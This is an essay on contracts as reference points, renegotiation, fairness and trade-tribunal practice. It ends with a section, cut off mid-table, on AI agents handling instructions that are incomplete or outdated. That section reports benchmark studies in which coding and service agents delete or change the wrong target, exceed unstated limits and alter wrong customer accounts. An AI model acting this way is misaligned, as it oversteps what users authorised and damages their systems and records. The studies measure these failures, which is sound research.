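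The buyer chose a type of contract, and two sellers then competed for it in an auction. In a rigid contract the auction fixed the price at no more than 75, so the parties could not trade if the cost turned out to be high. In a flexible contract the auction set only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the actual price, up to 140, once both sides knew the cost. Anyone who didn't trade received 10 points.

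If everyone had cared only about money, the flexible contract would have been better for buyers. Competition would have pushed the rigid contract's price and the flexible contract's minimum price down to 35, leaving the buyer 105 points under either contract when the cost was low. When the cost was high, the buyer would have made 45 points with a flexible contract and 10 with a rigid one. The buyer would have averaged 93 points with the flexible contract and 86 with the rigid one, but the students' results were different.

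| | Rigid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality, low cost | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality, high cost | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| Share of contracts | 50% | 50% |

Buyers with flexible contracts paid more and still got worse quality. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain this, because sellers cut quality more under the contract that paid them more. They seem to have accepted a low price when an auction had fixed it, but resented one when the buyer could have chosen to pay more.

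The two sides' combined average profits were almost the same under both contracts, though, at 96.0 points under the rigid one and 96.1 under the flexible one, so rigidity mainly moved money from sellers to buyers. The comparison also depends on the chosen numbers, and the flexible contract would have done better if high costs had been more common. Many buyers preferred the flexible contract anyway, and about half said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to risk ending up with only 10 points.

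Individual sellers mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded and 24 shaded only under flexible contracts. Another 7 shaded once under a rigid contract but more often under flexible ones. The other 10 clearly did not fit the theory.

In a second version, the experimenters lowered the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, the least a buyer could pay when the cost was high. Sellers then received slightly less in the high-cost rounds than before, yet the share providing normal quality rose from 70 to 95 percent. Apparently, sellers in the first version had resented buyers who could have paid more and didn't. With the lower maximum, only 37 percent of buyers chose the rigid contract.

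A third version replaced the auction with a random draw from the earlier auction prices. The share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent, although average prices were the same. Fehr and colleagues concluded that competition makes people accept terms they would otherwise resent.

### Promises about price and later revisions

Real parties often say in advance what they plan to do, and they can change a contract later. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2015), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, added each of these possibilities to the experiment in turn. They also reran the original version and got similar results.

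First they let buyers with flexible contracts announce, without binding themselves, the prices they planned to pay at each cost level. Shading under flexible contracts fell from 23 to 12 percent when the cost was low, and buyers chose those contracts 70 percent of the time instead of 52. Shading under rigid contracts was still only 4 percent, so the announcements reduced the problem but did not remove it.

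Only about half of these buyers made an announcement. Shading also fell when they stayed silent, perhaps because sellers took silence to mean the price would be low. Some buyers announced a high price and then paid a low one, and sellers punished them with much more shading. A vague assurance that the other side will be "looked after" if costs rise may therefore be worse than saying nothing.

In the other new version, buyers could replace the contract with a new price once they knew the cost, and sellers could not object. When buyers kept to the agreed price, sellers with rigid contracts shaded no more than in the original version. This suggests that a fixed price did not matter only because nobody could change it. If it had, these sellers would have resented low prices once buyers could change them.

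The reaction to a revision depended on its purpose:

- When the cost was high, buyers revised 80 percent of rigid contracts, raising the price so that trade could go ahead. Sellers shaded in 15 percent of these cases, about the same as under flexible contracts.
- When the cost was low, a few buyers cut the price to below what the auction had set. Sellers shaded in more than half of these cases.

The option to revise made the rigid contract more attractive. With that option, buyers under the rigid contract earned 85.4 points on average and sellers 17.8, a total of 103.2, compared with 97.0 in the original version. This supports many firms' practice of fixing a price and changing it only if the contract would otherwise fail. It also gives some support to Johnston's case for strict enforcement, since parties who expect to renegotiate lose less by leaving out an excuse.

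But the party who would pay more decided on these revisions. A promisor whose costs have risen usually has to ask the other side for money, whereas the sellers in this experiment could not ask for anything.

### When the seller asks for more

In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) describe an experiment in which a good is worth 100 points to the buyer if it arrives on the right day and 50 if it doesn't. The parties agree on a price for delivery on Wednesday, which has a 40 percent chance of being the right day. If another day turns out to be right, the buyer can ask to change the day, and the seller can demand a markup for the change. If the buyer rejects the markup, the seller delivers on Wednesday at the original price.

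Bartling and Schmidt separated the effect of the contract from that of bargaining power by giving other pairs the same choices and payoffs but no earlier contract. Sellers with a contract asked for an average markup of 14.9 points, and those without one asked for 27.0. About 21 percent of sellers with a contract made the change without asking for more money, compared with 9 percent of the others. Nearly all of those who had a contract and asked for nothing faced no extra cost, so they seem to have felt bound by their price as long as keeping it didn't hurt them.

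Buyers were also less willing to pay more once they had a contract. They rejected about 6 percent of markups of 25 points or less, while buyers without a contract rejected about 1 percent (1 of 77).

When two sellers competed for the original contract, the average starting price fell from 64.3 to 24.8 points, but the average markup rose to about 35. With the markup included, competition saved the buyer about 20 points rather than about 40. A buyer who pushes a supplier to the lowest possible price should therefore expect a larger demand if plans change.

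The published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015), reports the same effects for contracts that parties wrote with and without competition, although Hart and Moore had expected competition to make the contract a stronger reference point. This seems to contradict the random-price version of the Zurich experiment. One possible explanation is that a price seems fair because the parties agreed to it, whether or not the market is competitive. Sellers in Zurich no longer agreed to the price once the auction was replaced, while the parties in Bartling and Schmidt's Munich sessions always did.

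### Higher costs and shortages

Whether people think a price increase is fair depends on the reason for it. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians by telephone whether various price changes were fair. In one example, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82 percent called this unfair. In another, a shortage makes a grocer pay 30 cents more for each lettuce, and the grocer raises the price by 30 cents, which 79 percent found acceptable.

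Respondents drew a similar distinction between rent increases. Three-quarters accepted a landlord raising the rent to cover higher costs, even though the tenant would have to move. But 91 percent thought it unfair for a landlord to add $40 a month after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to leave.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained judgments of fairness with two entitlements. Customers feel entitled to the terms they are used to, and they accept that a firm is entitled to its usual profit. They therefore consider it fair for a firm to raise its price to protect that profit, but not to exploit a customer's need.

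The surveys give clearer support for passing on a cost when the seller hasn't promised a price. The grocer had not agreed to keep selling lettuces at the old price, whereas a supplier with a fixed-price contract has made that kind of promise. On Posner's reasoning in Carbon County, the buyer has already paid for protection against this kind of increase, and might see even an honest request to cover costs as an attempt to take that protection back. Bartling and Schmidt's results don't show whether buyers would react this way, because their sellers were also offering something new, delivery on a different day.

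### Asking for a new price

Suppose a manufacturer has promised machines at $10,000 each, a new tariff adds $1,200 to the cost of each, and the market price rises to $13,000. The buyer is more likely to accept a $1,200 surcharge, supported by customs bills, than an increase to the market price. The manufacturer's case is stronger if it would otherwise have to stop delivering, and if it offers to remove the surcharge when the tariff ends. Hart and Moore likewise expect parties to accept a price change more readily if it has an objective justification, such as an extra service from the seller.

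Using a legal right to get a better deal may still seem unfair. The legal scholar Wilkinson-Ryan points to evidence that people rely on moral intuitions and social norms, as well as the written terms, to decide what a contract requires. A manufacturer with a good claim to excuse may be able to get $13,000 for each machine by threatening to cancel, but the buyer may then be less willing to help when the manufacturer needs more time for a delivery.

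Hart and Moore's theory suggests another drawback of the vague law that Givati and colleagues recommend. In the example of the shop that could not pay its rent, a court equally likely to rule for either side left room for any settlement between $20,000 and $50,000. If each side feels entitled to the end of that range it prefers, their grievances add up to $30,000 wherever they settle. With θ at 0.2, they would lose $6,000, perhaps because the landlord puts off repairs and the tenant neglects the premises. That is still much less than the $40,000 a bankruptcy would waste. But if the tenant could have survived anyway, the vague law would have caused a quarrel without preventing a bankruptcy.

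### Students, firms and small stakes

These experiments used small sums. In the 2011 experiment, the students earned about 59 Swiss francs for two hours, and a seller who shaded gave up a third of a franc to cost the buyer about 2.70. It is far from clear that a shipping company would give up a substantial sum to retaliate. Firms can also overrule an angry manager, and they may want to keep the customer.

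But shading doesn't have to be expensive. A supplier can refuse a small favour or answer a question a day late, and the people who do this often don't own the firm or bear the loss of goodwill. Hart and Moore cite several studies of workers who performed badly after what they saw as bad treatment. In one, where real salaries were at stake, Alexandre Mas found that police in New Jersey made fewer arrests in the months after an arbitrator chose their employer's pay offer over their own.

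In the Zurich experiment, low quality cost the seller extra, but outside the laboratory it usually saves money. A caterer, for example, may use cheaper ingredients to increase profit, without feeling any grievance. Fehr and colleagues made low quality costly so that greed could not explain it, but they thought this probably made the effect stronger. Where low quality saves the seller money, a fixed price may do less to protect quality than their results suggest.

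Other researchers have found that the results depend on the design of the experiment. According to Bartling and Schmidt, Mathias Erlei and Christian Reinhold found that sellers also react to the buyer's choice of contract, since a flexible contract can seem generous and a rigid one greedy. When Jordi Brandts, Gary Charness and Matthew Ellman let buyers and sellers talk freely about how they would use a flexible contract, it became much more efficient than the rigid one, and people chose it considerably more often. Their experiment had no competition before signing, which may be part of the reason. It also resembles many business relationships more closely than an exchange of price announcements between strangers does.

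Evidence from real traders is limited but consistent with the laboratory results. Bartling and Schmidt mention a field experiment in India in which wholesalers of custom-made pens often refused to renegotiate a price when the other side tried to exploit their position. Unlike the laboratory results, these refusals are hard to attribute to resentment alone, because a trader may also refuse to avoid facing the same demand again.

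The case that people care about agreed prices is fairly strong. The size of θ for a pair of companies is much less certain, so nobody can yet calculate how much flexibility a commercial contract should have.

### Agreeing on principles in advance

The parties can't fix a price for every event, and leaving the price open encourages each of them to expect too much. David Frydlinger, a lawyer, and Oliver Hart suggested in a 2019 working paper, *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, that the parties instead write guiding principles into the contract and use them to deal with whatever it doesn't cover. The principles include honesty, reciprocity, loyalty to the other side's interests, and equity in dividing costs and gains.

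Agreed principles are meant to narrow the range of outcomes that each side can claim in good faith. Suppose a manufacturer and its customer have agreed that neither will profit from the other's emergency, and that they will share their cost records before proposing a new price. If a tariff is then imposed, the manufacturer can still ask for $1,200, but it can hardly ask for $3,000, and the customer will find it harder to refuse to talk. The parties also have to discuss these principles before anything goes wrong, when neither knows which side the principles will help.

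The price announcements in Zurich offer some indirect support, since they roughly halved shading under flexible contracts when costs were low, even though they were not binding. They also suggest that a firm that promises loyalty and then insists on every legal advantage may cause more resentment than one that promised only to follow the contract.

Principles can be vague as well. "Equity" could mean splitting a $1,200 tariff equally, dividing it according to profit margins, or leaving it with the manufacturer because the customer paid for a fixed price. Each side will tend to prefer the reading that costs it least. Supporters point to successful examples, such as a logistics contract between Dell and FedEx, but firms that adopt such principles probably already want to cooperate. A better test would randomly assign the principles to similar contracts and compare how the parties handle the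 next large change in costs.

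## Distinguish rules for continuing relationships from rules for disputes at their end

Many firms adjust their deals to changed circumstances without first agreeing on principles, and often without looking at the contract. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly from manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin. By law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller expectation damages. But all ten purchasing agents asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople asked said they often had to accept such cancellations.

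Even when a detailed contract covered the problem, the two sides often negotiated as if they had no contract. Only five of 12 purchasing agents had been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none had been through a trial. Suppliers gave way because they wanted more orders, and buyers gave way because they might need a favour in the next shortage. Legal rights still had some influence, since it is easier to demand something that both sides accept as a right than to beg for it.

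A court deciding whether a buyer may cancel could treat this practice as the default. But people who hope to go on trading may accept things they would never want a judge to impose.

### The grain traders' tribunal

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, courts should read a contract in light of trade custom and the parties' own conduct, under that contract and in earlier dealings. This can matter a great deal when circumstances change. In Columbia Nitrogen v Royster (1971), a buyer had agreed to take at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year for three years. When the market price collapsed, the buyer ordered only part of that amount. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard evidence that fertiliser companies usually adjusted such terms, and that these two companies had often done so before.

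Lisa Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) examines the rules and decisions of a tribunal that takes the opposite approach. The tribunal belongs to the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA), an American trade body that began arbitrating disputes in 1896. Members must bring their disputes with each other to the association, which can expel anyone who ignores a ruling. Under the NGFA's arbitration rules (2025), three people who know the trade and have no commercial interest in the result decide each case. They apply the association's trade rules, which are written defaults on matters such as delivery, damages and excuse.

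Bernstein found that these arbitrators did not let custom or past conduct change a written term or a trade rule, even though they should be better than any judge at recognising a custom. Bernstein (2007) reports in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, a favourable report that the association hosts on its website, that they turn to unwritten custom only when neither the contract nor the rules cover the issue.

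Bernstein explained this by distinguishing two sets of norms. Traders follow relationship-preserving norms while they deal with each other, and often make concessions under them. They want a third party to apply endgame norms once the relationship has broken down. In her view, courts that follow the Code often apply relationship-preserving norms to disputes that they should decide under endgame norms.

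The same traders can sensibly want leniency while their relationship continues and strict rules for disputes at its end, because they know things about each other that they could not prove. Bernstein describes a buyer who keeps some stock and gives extra time to sellers who tried to deliver promptly. Sellers who expect this can spend less on avoiding delays, so they may quote him a lower price. But he wants to be able to insist on the deadline if a seller starts putting him last because he is so accommodating. After years of dealing with a seller, he can often tell whether this is happening, but proving it to an arbitrator would be expensive. A strict deadline that he can choose not to enforce therefore works better for him than a clause that excuses only careful sellers.

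### A late delivery forgiven five times

Suppose a mill agrees to buy 1,000 tons of maize a month for a year at $200 a ton, with each load due on the first. The first five loads arrive a week late. The mill has enough stock, so it accepts them without comment. The seller then sends the sixth load to a customer who offers more, and plans to supply the mill a week later. This time the mill has almost run out of maize. It buys 1,000 tons elsewhere at $230, refuses the late load, stops dealing with the seller, and claims the extra $30,000 it paid.

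A tribunal that follows the NGFA's approach looks at the date in the contract and awards the $30,000. A court might instead decide that the mill had agreed to a week's leeway by accepting five late loads, and so award it nothing.

The second approach also changes what the mill does when the first load is late. Suppose a formal objection would cost it $2,000 in paperwork and ill will. If the mill loses no rights by staying silent, it won't object. If staying silent could forfeit a later claim for $30,000, it will object whenever it thinks the chance of needing that claim is above 1 in 15. The rule is meant to respect the parties' flexibility, but it would make them less flexible by encouraging formal objections.

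The strength of this effect depends on the cost of objecting. Enforcing past tolerance would do little harm if the mill could spend $50 on a friendly note that accepted the late load but kept the contract date for future ones. The Code also lets a party withdraw a waiver of a future deadline by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver so heavily that withdrawing it would be unjust. After the fifth load, the mill could have written that the sixth must be on time.

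But such notes may not always work. Benesch's *Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that repeatedly accepting late deliveries can weaken even clauses that forbid oral changes or preserve a party's rights after a breach. In some American states, a consistent pattern of conduct can outweigh the written contract. A purchasing clerk may also forget to send the note, or worry that it will sound like a threat.

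Strict enforcement has its own danger, which appears if the market price falls.

| Market price when the sixth load is late | Tribunal applies the contract date | Tribunal enforces the past leeway |
|---|---|---|
| $230 a ton | Mill recovers $30,000 | Mill recovers nothing |
| $170 a ton | Mill can refuse the load and save $30,000 | Mill must take the load at $200 a ton |

In the second row, the mill may have plenty of stock and use a harmless delay as a pretext for escaping a bad bargain. The seller may even have booked its lorries for the seventh of the month because nobody had ever complained. Under a strict rule, concern for its reputation is the main thing that stops the mill from using this pretext. Bernstein's case for strict adjudication is therefore much stronger in a trade where people hear about such behaviour.

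### How the cotton trade deals with breach

Cotton is one such trade. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) draws on arbitration records, interviews and surveys to show how merchants and textile mills handle disputes. A Board of Appeals hears most disputes between merchants and mills. It has one arbitrator from each side's trade association and decides on documents alone, with the parties' names removed. The Memphis Cotton Exchange runs another tribunal, mainly for disputes between merchants.

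Its records from 1944 to 1990 show that traders often accepted late payment, late delivery or substitute goods several times before they filed a claim. The arbitrators did not hold these concessions against them. In a 1957 case, a seller said the buyer's employee had told him he "could take all the time needed" to deliver. The arbitrators replied that the contracts gave a definite date and that any other agreement should have been in writing.

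Cotton traders have a particular reason to be forgiving, because it is hard to tell bad faith from bad luck in a business that depends on the weather. A separate body settles disputes about quality, and in 1972 it arranged for government cotton examiners to do the inspections. These can show that a bale is below grade, but not whether the seller knew it. A mill that punished every bad bale would end many relationships with honest merchants, so it makes fewer mistakes if it waits for a pattern of bad bales.

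The trade's rules fix many of the remedies and set short deadlines for claiming them. For example, if members of the Memphis exchange find that bales have the wrong density, they settle the difference in market value, provided the buyer claims within ten days of the invoice. The tribunals don't award more for a deliberate breach than for an accidental one. Bernstein argues that they could rarely tell the two apart, so in practice the higher damages would have to be available for both. Merchants would then spend too much on avoiding accidental breaches, and mills would have a reason to complain about trivial defects.

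Gossip supplies the extra penalty. One merchant told Bernstein that he had kept quiet about a trader who delivered late without realising that the delay mattered, but had talked about another who was "looking for any loop-hole to avoid a financial loss." Gossip works better after several incidents, since each story makes the others more credible. It can also penalise a trader heavily without enriching the person who complains, so that person has less reason to invent a breach.

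This system has lasted since the mid-1800s, through extreme price movements, but the loss from a large enough shock can outweigh the value of continuing to trade. Suppose a merchant expects to earn $100,000 from future business with a mill. He will absorb a $40,000 loss on one contract to keep that business, but he may break the contract to avoid a $400,000 loss. The mill then needs a tribunal, because the relationship no longer protects it.

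The Board of Appeals heard 28 cases between 1975 and 1996. Bernstein classed 54 percent, or about 15, as clear endgame disputes, in which the parties did not intend to deal again, usually because of events such as insolvency, a change of owner or a retirement. Another 18 percent arose from a government subsidy programme that made large sums depend on who held the cotton on a particular day. These figures fit her theory, but they come from very few cases. Arbitrators also see only the disputes that the parties failed to settle, so endgames would probably be common in their records under any set of rules.

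In 1967, the chairman of a very large cotton company wrote to the merchants' association to ask for the name of a seller who had refused to accept an arbitration ruling because a crop failure made it impossible for him to deliver. Bernstein quotes the chairman as pointing out that another seller had offered to deliver the same cotton for 8 cents more. He considered this a price increase, which the seller had promised to bear. One angry letter can't establish how the whole trade regarded pleas of excuse, but it does show what a seller risked by insisting on one.

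### The case for using custom

In 2000, Jody Kraus and Steven Walt defended the Code's practice of reading custom into contracts, which they called the incorporation strategy. They argued that a method of interpretation should keep down the combined cost of writing terms and of courts misreading them. Custom saves parties from writing out what everyone in their trade already understands. Courts will sometimes misread a custom, but they can misread a written term too, so examples of mistakes about custom don't show that a literal approach is cheaper. Gillette (2004) similarly summarizes the reply to Bernstein, which is that she has at most identified some conditions in which incorporation works badly.

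In *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, David Charny (1996) questioned whether the grain traders had rejected custom at all, because the NGFA's rules are largely a collection of the industry's own norms. The traders chose some of their customs, wrote them down, and had arbitrators enforce them. By 1996 they had amended the grain rules 58 times. Members of a trade with no such rulebook might prefer a judge who sometimes gets custom wrong to one who ignores it. Charny thought the evidence on which they would prefer was evenly balanced.

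This is a good reason not to extend Bernstein's findings to every contract, but a weaker objection to her point about concessions. Traders can want arbitrators to enforce a custom that the trade has discussed, voted on and published, and still want to keep control of individual concessions, such as a week's grace that one mill allowed one seller.

Charny also worried about naive traders who rely on informal norms because they don't know that a tribunal will ignore them. NGFA members can attend seminars on the rules and read past decisions, but a small farmer selling to one of them may know only that the buyer has never objected to a late load.

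Some grain tribunals do take concessions into account. In an Australian case published by the grain trade body NACMA (2010), a buyer had until ten o'clock the next morning to provide documents. The arbitrators held that the seller had extended this deadline by signing the transfer of title without reserving its rights. They advised traders in that position to consider reserving their rights when they accept goods. However, the ruling concerned a single transaction, and treating five favours as a promise of a sixth would go much further.

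### Disputes that do not end the relationship

Bernstein's distinction is clearest when a formal claim marks the end of the parties' relationship. Charny pointed out that it does so only in some settings. For example, employees keep working while their union takes a pay dispute to arbitration, and some return to their jobs after an arbitrator finds that the employer dismissed them unlawfully.

Eric Feldman's 2006 study of Tokyo's tuna market gives a commercial example. Buyers at the Tsukiji auctions bid on whole tuna and may find hidden damage when they cut the fish open. They can take the fish to a specialised market tribunal, the tuna court, which quickly decides whether to reduce the price. The same people meet again at later auctions. Feldman argued that this formal procedure helps them stay on good terms, although many scholars had assumed that members of close groups avoid formal claims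 for fear of damaging their relationships.

Bernstein's own evidence includes milder cases of this. Several cotton mills said they would deal again with a merchant who had lost an arbitration and paid, though two would wait a year or two first. Charny suggested distinguishing instead between norms for sharing losses and norms for punishing wrongdoing. On his account, traders split a loss when they are on good terms and punish someone who deliberately breaks the rules, and neither response has to end the relationship. This fits the merchant who gossiped only about the trader looking for a loophole. It also suggests that a tribunal should consider why a seller was late, which Bernstein thinks tribunals usually cannot find out.

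Strict rules work unusually well for grain and cotton because both have standard grades and a market price, which let an arbitrator calculate damages from a few documents. Traders also deal with each other repeatedly, and news of bad behaviour spreads. A custom-built machine has no market price, and its buyer may never order another. Macaulay sampled manufacturers, none of which made food or textiles, and his remark that firms usually adjust deals without a dispute covers only areas of business that are not speculative. His findings and Bernstein's therefore describe quite different kinds of trade, and neither study shows what the machine makers in his sample would want from an arbitrator.

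More recent interviews suggest that firms can cooperate informally and still use their contracts. Bozovic and Hadfield found that companies relied on informal ways of enforcing their deals, much as the companies Macaulay studied had, but also wrote contracts for the particular deal, took legal advice on them when problems arose, and often amended them. Their sample was small, and they present the result as only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a concession that such firms leave out of the contract is more likely to be a favour than a lasting change, because they tend to write down changes they want to keep.

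### What past tolerance shows

Past tolerance is most useful as evidence of what a contract means when the contract is vague. If the mill's contract had said "prompt delivery" and the mill had accepted five loads that each arrived a week after it ordered them, that would be good evidence of what both sides meant by "prompt". The same conduct is much weaker evidence when the contract names the first of the month, because the mill may have known its rights and chosen not to use them. Bernstein's work therefore gives some support to Schwartz and Scott's literal reading of contracts between firms, but only where the contract has a clear term.

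A party's generosity over small losses is also weak evidence that it meant to bear a large one. A mill that put up with delays when it had plenty of stock has not shown how it would treat a delay that costs it $30,000. In Columbia Nitrogen, a jury would likewise need to know whether the companies' earlier adjustments had involved losses anywhere near those from a collapse in the price of phosphate.

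Tolerance can still mislead the person who benefits from it. If the seller booked its lorries for the seventh because the mill had never objected to delivery then, the mill should have to give notice before it insists on delivery on the first again. Notice gives the seller time to change its plans without giving it a permanent extra week. The mill need not give notice if the seller knew it was being done a favour, or if the seller was late because it had sold the mill's maize to someone else.

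Experiments on contracts as reference points suggest that strict enforcement may also cause resentment, which is harmful if the parties still depend on each other's goodwill. Once they have stopped dealing, the resentful party has little performance left to withhold. While they are still trading, past concessions are a fair guide to what the other side would accept. Suppose a buyer has twice released a supplier from a delivery after a storm. The supplier can reasonably expect the same answer after a third storm of similar severity, but it should ask before it cancels the lorries.

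## Check what AI agents do when instructions do not cover a change

A supplier who isn't sure whether a storm excuses it can call the buyer. An AI agent can usually message its user, and AI developers publish guidance on when it should. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, instructs a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). The model should also control the side effects of its work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details while taking care over its effects on the real world.

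*Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's equivalent document for its general-purpose models. A summary, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude has several principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its models, and the people who use them. The constitution offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values.

A phrase like "as appropriate" is much like a vague standard in a contract. The agent has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption, so we can't tell from the wording alone what it will do.

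An instruction can fail to cover a situation because it was vague from the start or because the facts changed later. "Delete the old branch" is vague if a software project has three old branches. "Buy the $40 shirt" is clear until the shop raises the price to $70, just as the contract in Taylor v Caldwell was clear until the hall burned down. A careful reader can find the gap in a vague instruction by rereading it, but a clear instruction still looks complete after the facts change, so the agent has to notice the change itself.

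### Instructions that were vague from the start

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 jobs, varying how clearly it stated the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They switched off the prompts that normally require a person to approve each step. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, none of which was among the strongest models of 2026.

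The agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Among the runs in which it took some action, the figure was 56 to 68 percent.

Most of the trouble came from unclear targets. When the instruction named a unique target, 68 percent of the runs in which an agent acted ended safely. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 9 percent did. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64 percent on shared or production systems.

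How often an agent asked questions depended partly on its harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness, but in only 10.5 percent in another harness, OpenCode. More questions may not mean more safety. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. Perhaps nearly all those requests were harmless, but people who approve almost everything may have stopped reading the requests.

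*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in four harnesses in October. The models were two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6, plus GLM-5.3. The study started with 48 tasks that had complete instructions, then made part of each instruction ambiguous or removed it, much as Arbel and Hoffman hid clauses from real contracts. The table shows the average results when information was missing.

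| What the instruction left out | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row shows that the agents seldom guess a limit that nobody has stated. The researchers supplied tools that broke the limits, removed the rule against using them, and then scored the agents by that rule. The agents that used these tools were therefore not disobeying an instruction, and when agents knew the limits, they kept to them almost every time. Failing to guess an unstated limit is still a serious weakness if a change in circumstances makes a new limit necessary.

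Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. The AM-Bench team estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the limits were missing, mainly because agents rarely asked about limits.

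Performance on clear tasks was a poor predictor of performance on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. The harness also affected performance. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

### The cost of asking late

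Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as work goes on. They removed information from 84 instructions and gave it to the agents at fixed points in the task. The table covers tasks with an unclear goal. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| When the agent learned the goal | Tool-use tasks | Code-repair tasks |
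|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 50% of the way through | 44% | 67% |
| 90% of the way through | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

On the tool-use tasks, an answer that came halfway through had lost nearly all its value. On code repair, even a very late answer raised the success rate from 46 to 71 percent, which contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each group was small, with about 20 combinations of task and model.

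They then ran three models through 100 sessions each of simulated office work and let them decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These questions came too late by the standard of the tool-use tasks, but it is doubtful that the standard applies to the office tasks. When the goal of an office task was unclear, agents succeeded 11 percent of the time with an early answer and 12 percent with none, so earlier questions might not have helped. Asking more often didn't bring more success either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 percent of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 percent.

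An agent can't ask about a change before it happens, but late answers lose value here too, because the agent may have to undo any step it takes on the old assumption. The relevant delay is the time between the change and the question.

### Clear instructions that rest on a false assumption

Sometimes an instruction is complete but rests on a false assumption. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two people of that name have reservations. The researchers varied how much the agent's search revealed and recorded how often it cancelled a reservation. They tested 36 earlier agents and, in October, three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the results across 16 tasks like this one.

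| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count showing two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were far more careful, but only when the search indicated that there was a second record. If it showed a count of two, they always opened the second record and then did not act. They acted about as often with the second record completely hidden as they did if it didn't exist.

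In another set of tasks, the user stated the assumption. For example, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and added, "It is empty," but the folder's record showed one item. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably deleted empty folders, the average agent went ahead in 28 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent when the user did not state the assumption. The newest models never acted on a false statement of this kind.

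The stated assumption gave the agents something to check. They wouldn't have that with the assumptions that interested Eisenberg, which people think are too obvious to state. Stating an assumption doesn't always help, either. When the user added that there was only one matching reservation, 18 of the earlier agents became more likely to act even though the count was two, and the average rose from 65 to 78 percent.

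Zhao and colleagues also tested a customer-service system in which two customers shared a name and postcode. When the search returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Making the search return an account only after the user gave the right street prevented these errors. A better model can't replace this kind of check, because it can't respond to information its tools don't return.

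*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated shopping, email and music apps, with a language model playing the user. It scored vague requests separately from requests that circumstances had made impossible, such as exchanging a shirt for a size that is out of stock. In July, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly handled 50 percent of the vague requests, 62 percent of the impossible ones, and 61 percent of the cases that required the user's approval, for instance because a price had gone up. In some of the approval cases, the user had told the agent in advance to check, so the instructions did cover what to do.

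Agents often failed because they didn't get the information they needed from the user. Giving GPT-5.5 all the user's answers in advance raised its success rate from 42 to 78 percent. But the shirt was already out of stock when the agent started work, so the agent could discover the problem before doing much.

### Changes that happen during the task

The closest match to an unforeseen change is in *SWE-Shift*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different Huang and Li). They let a coding agent begin a task and saved its work partway through. They then continued from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change such as a colleague editing the code, a tool no longer accepting the old commands, or the user revising the goal. They tested 17 systems on 120 such scenarios in October.

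| System | Success without a change | Success after a change |
|---|---|---|
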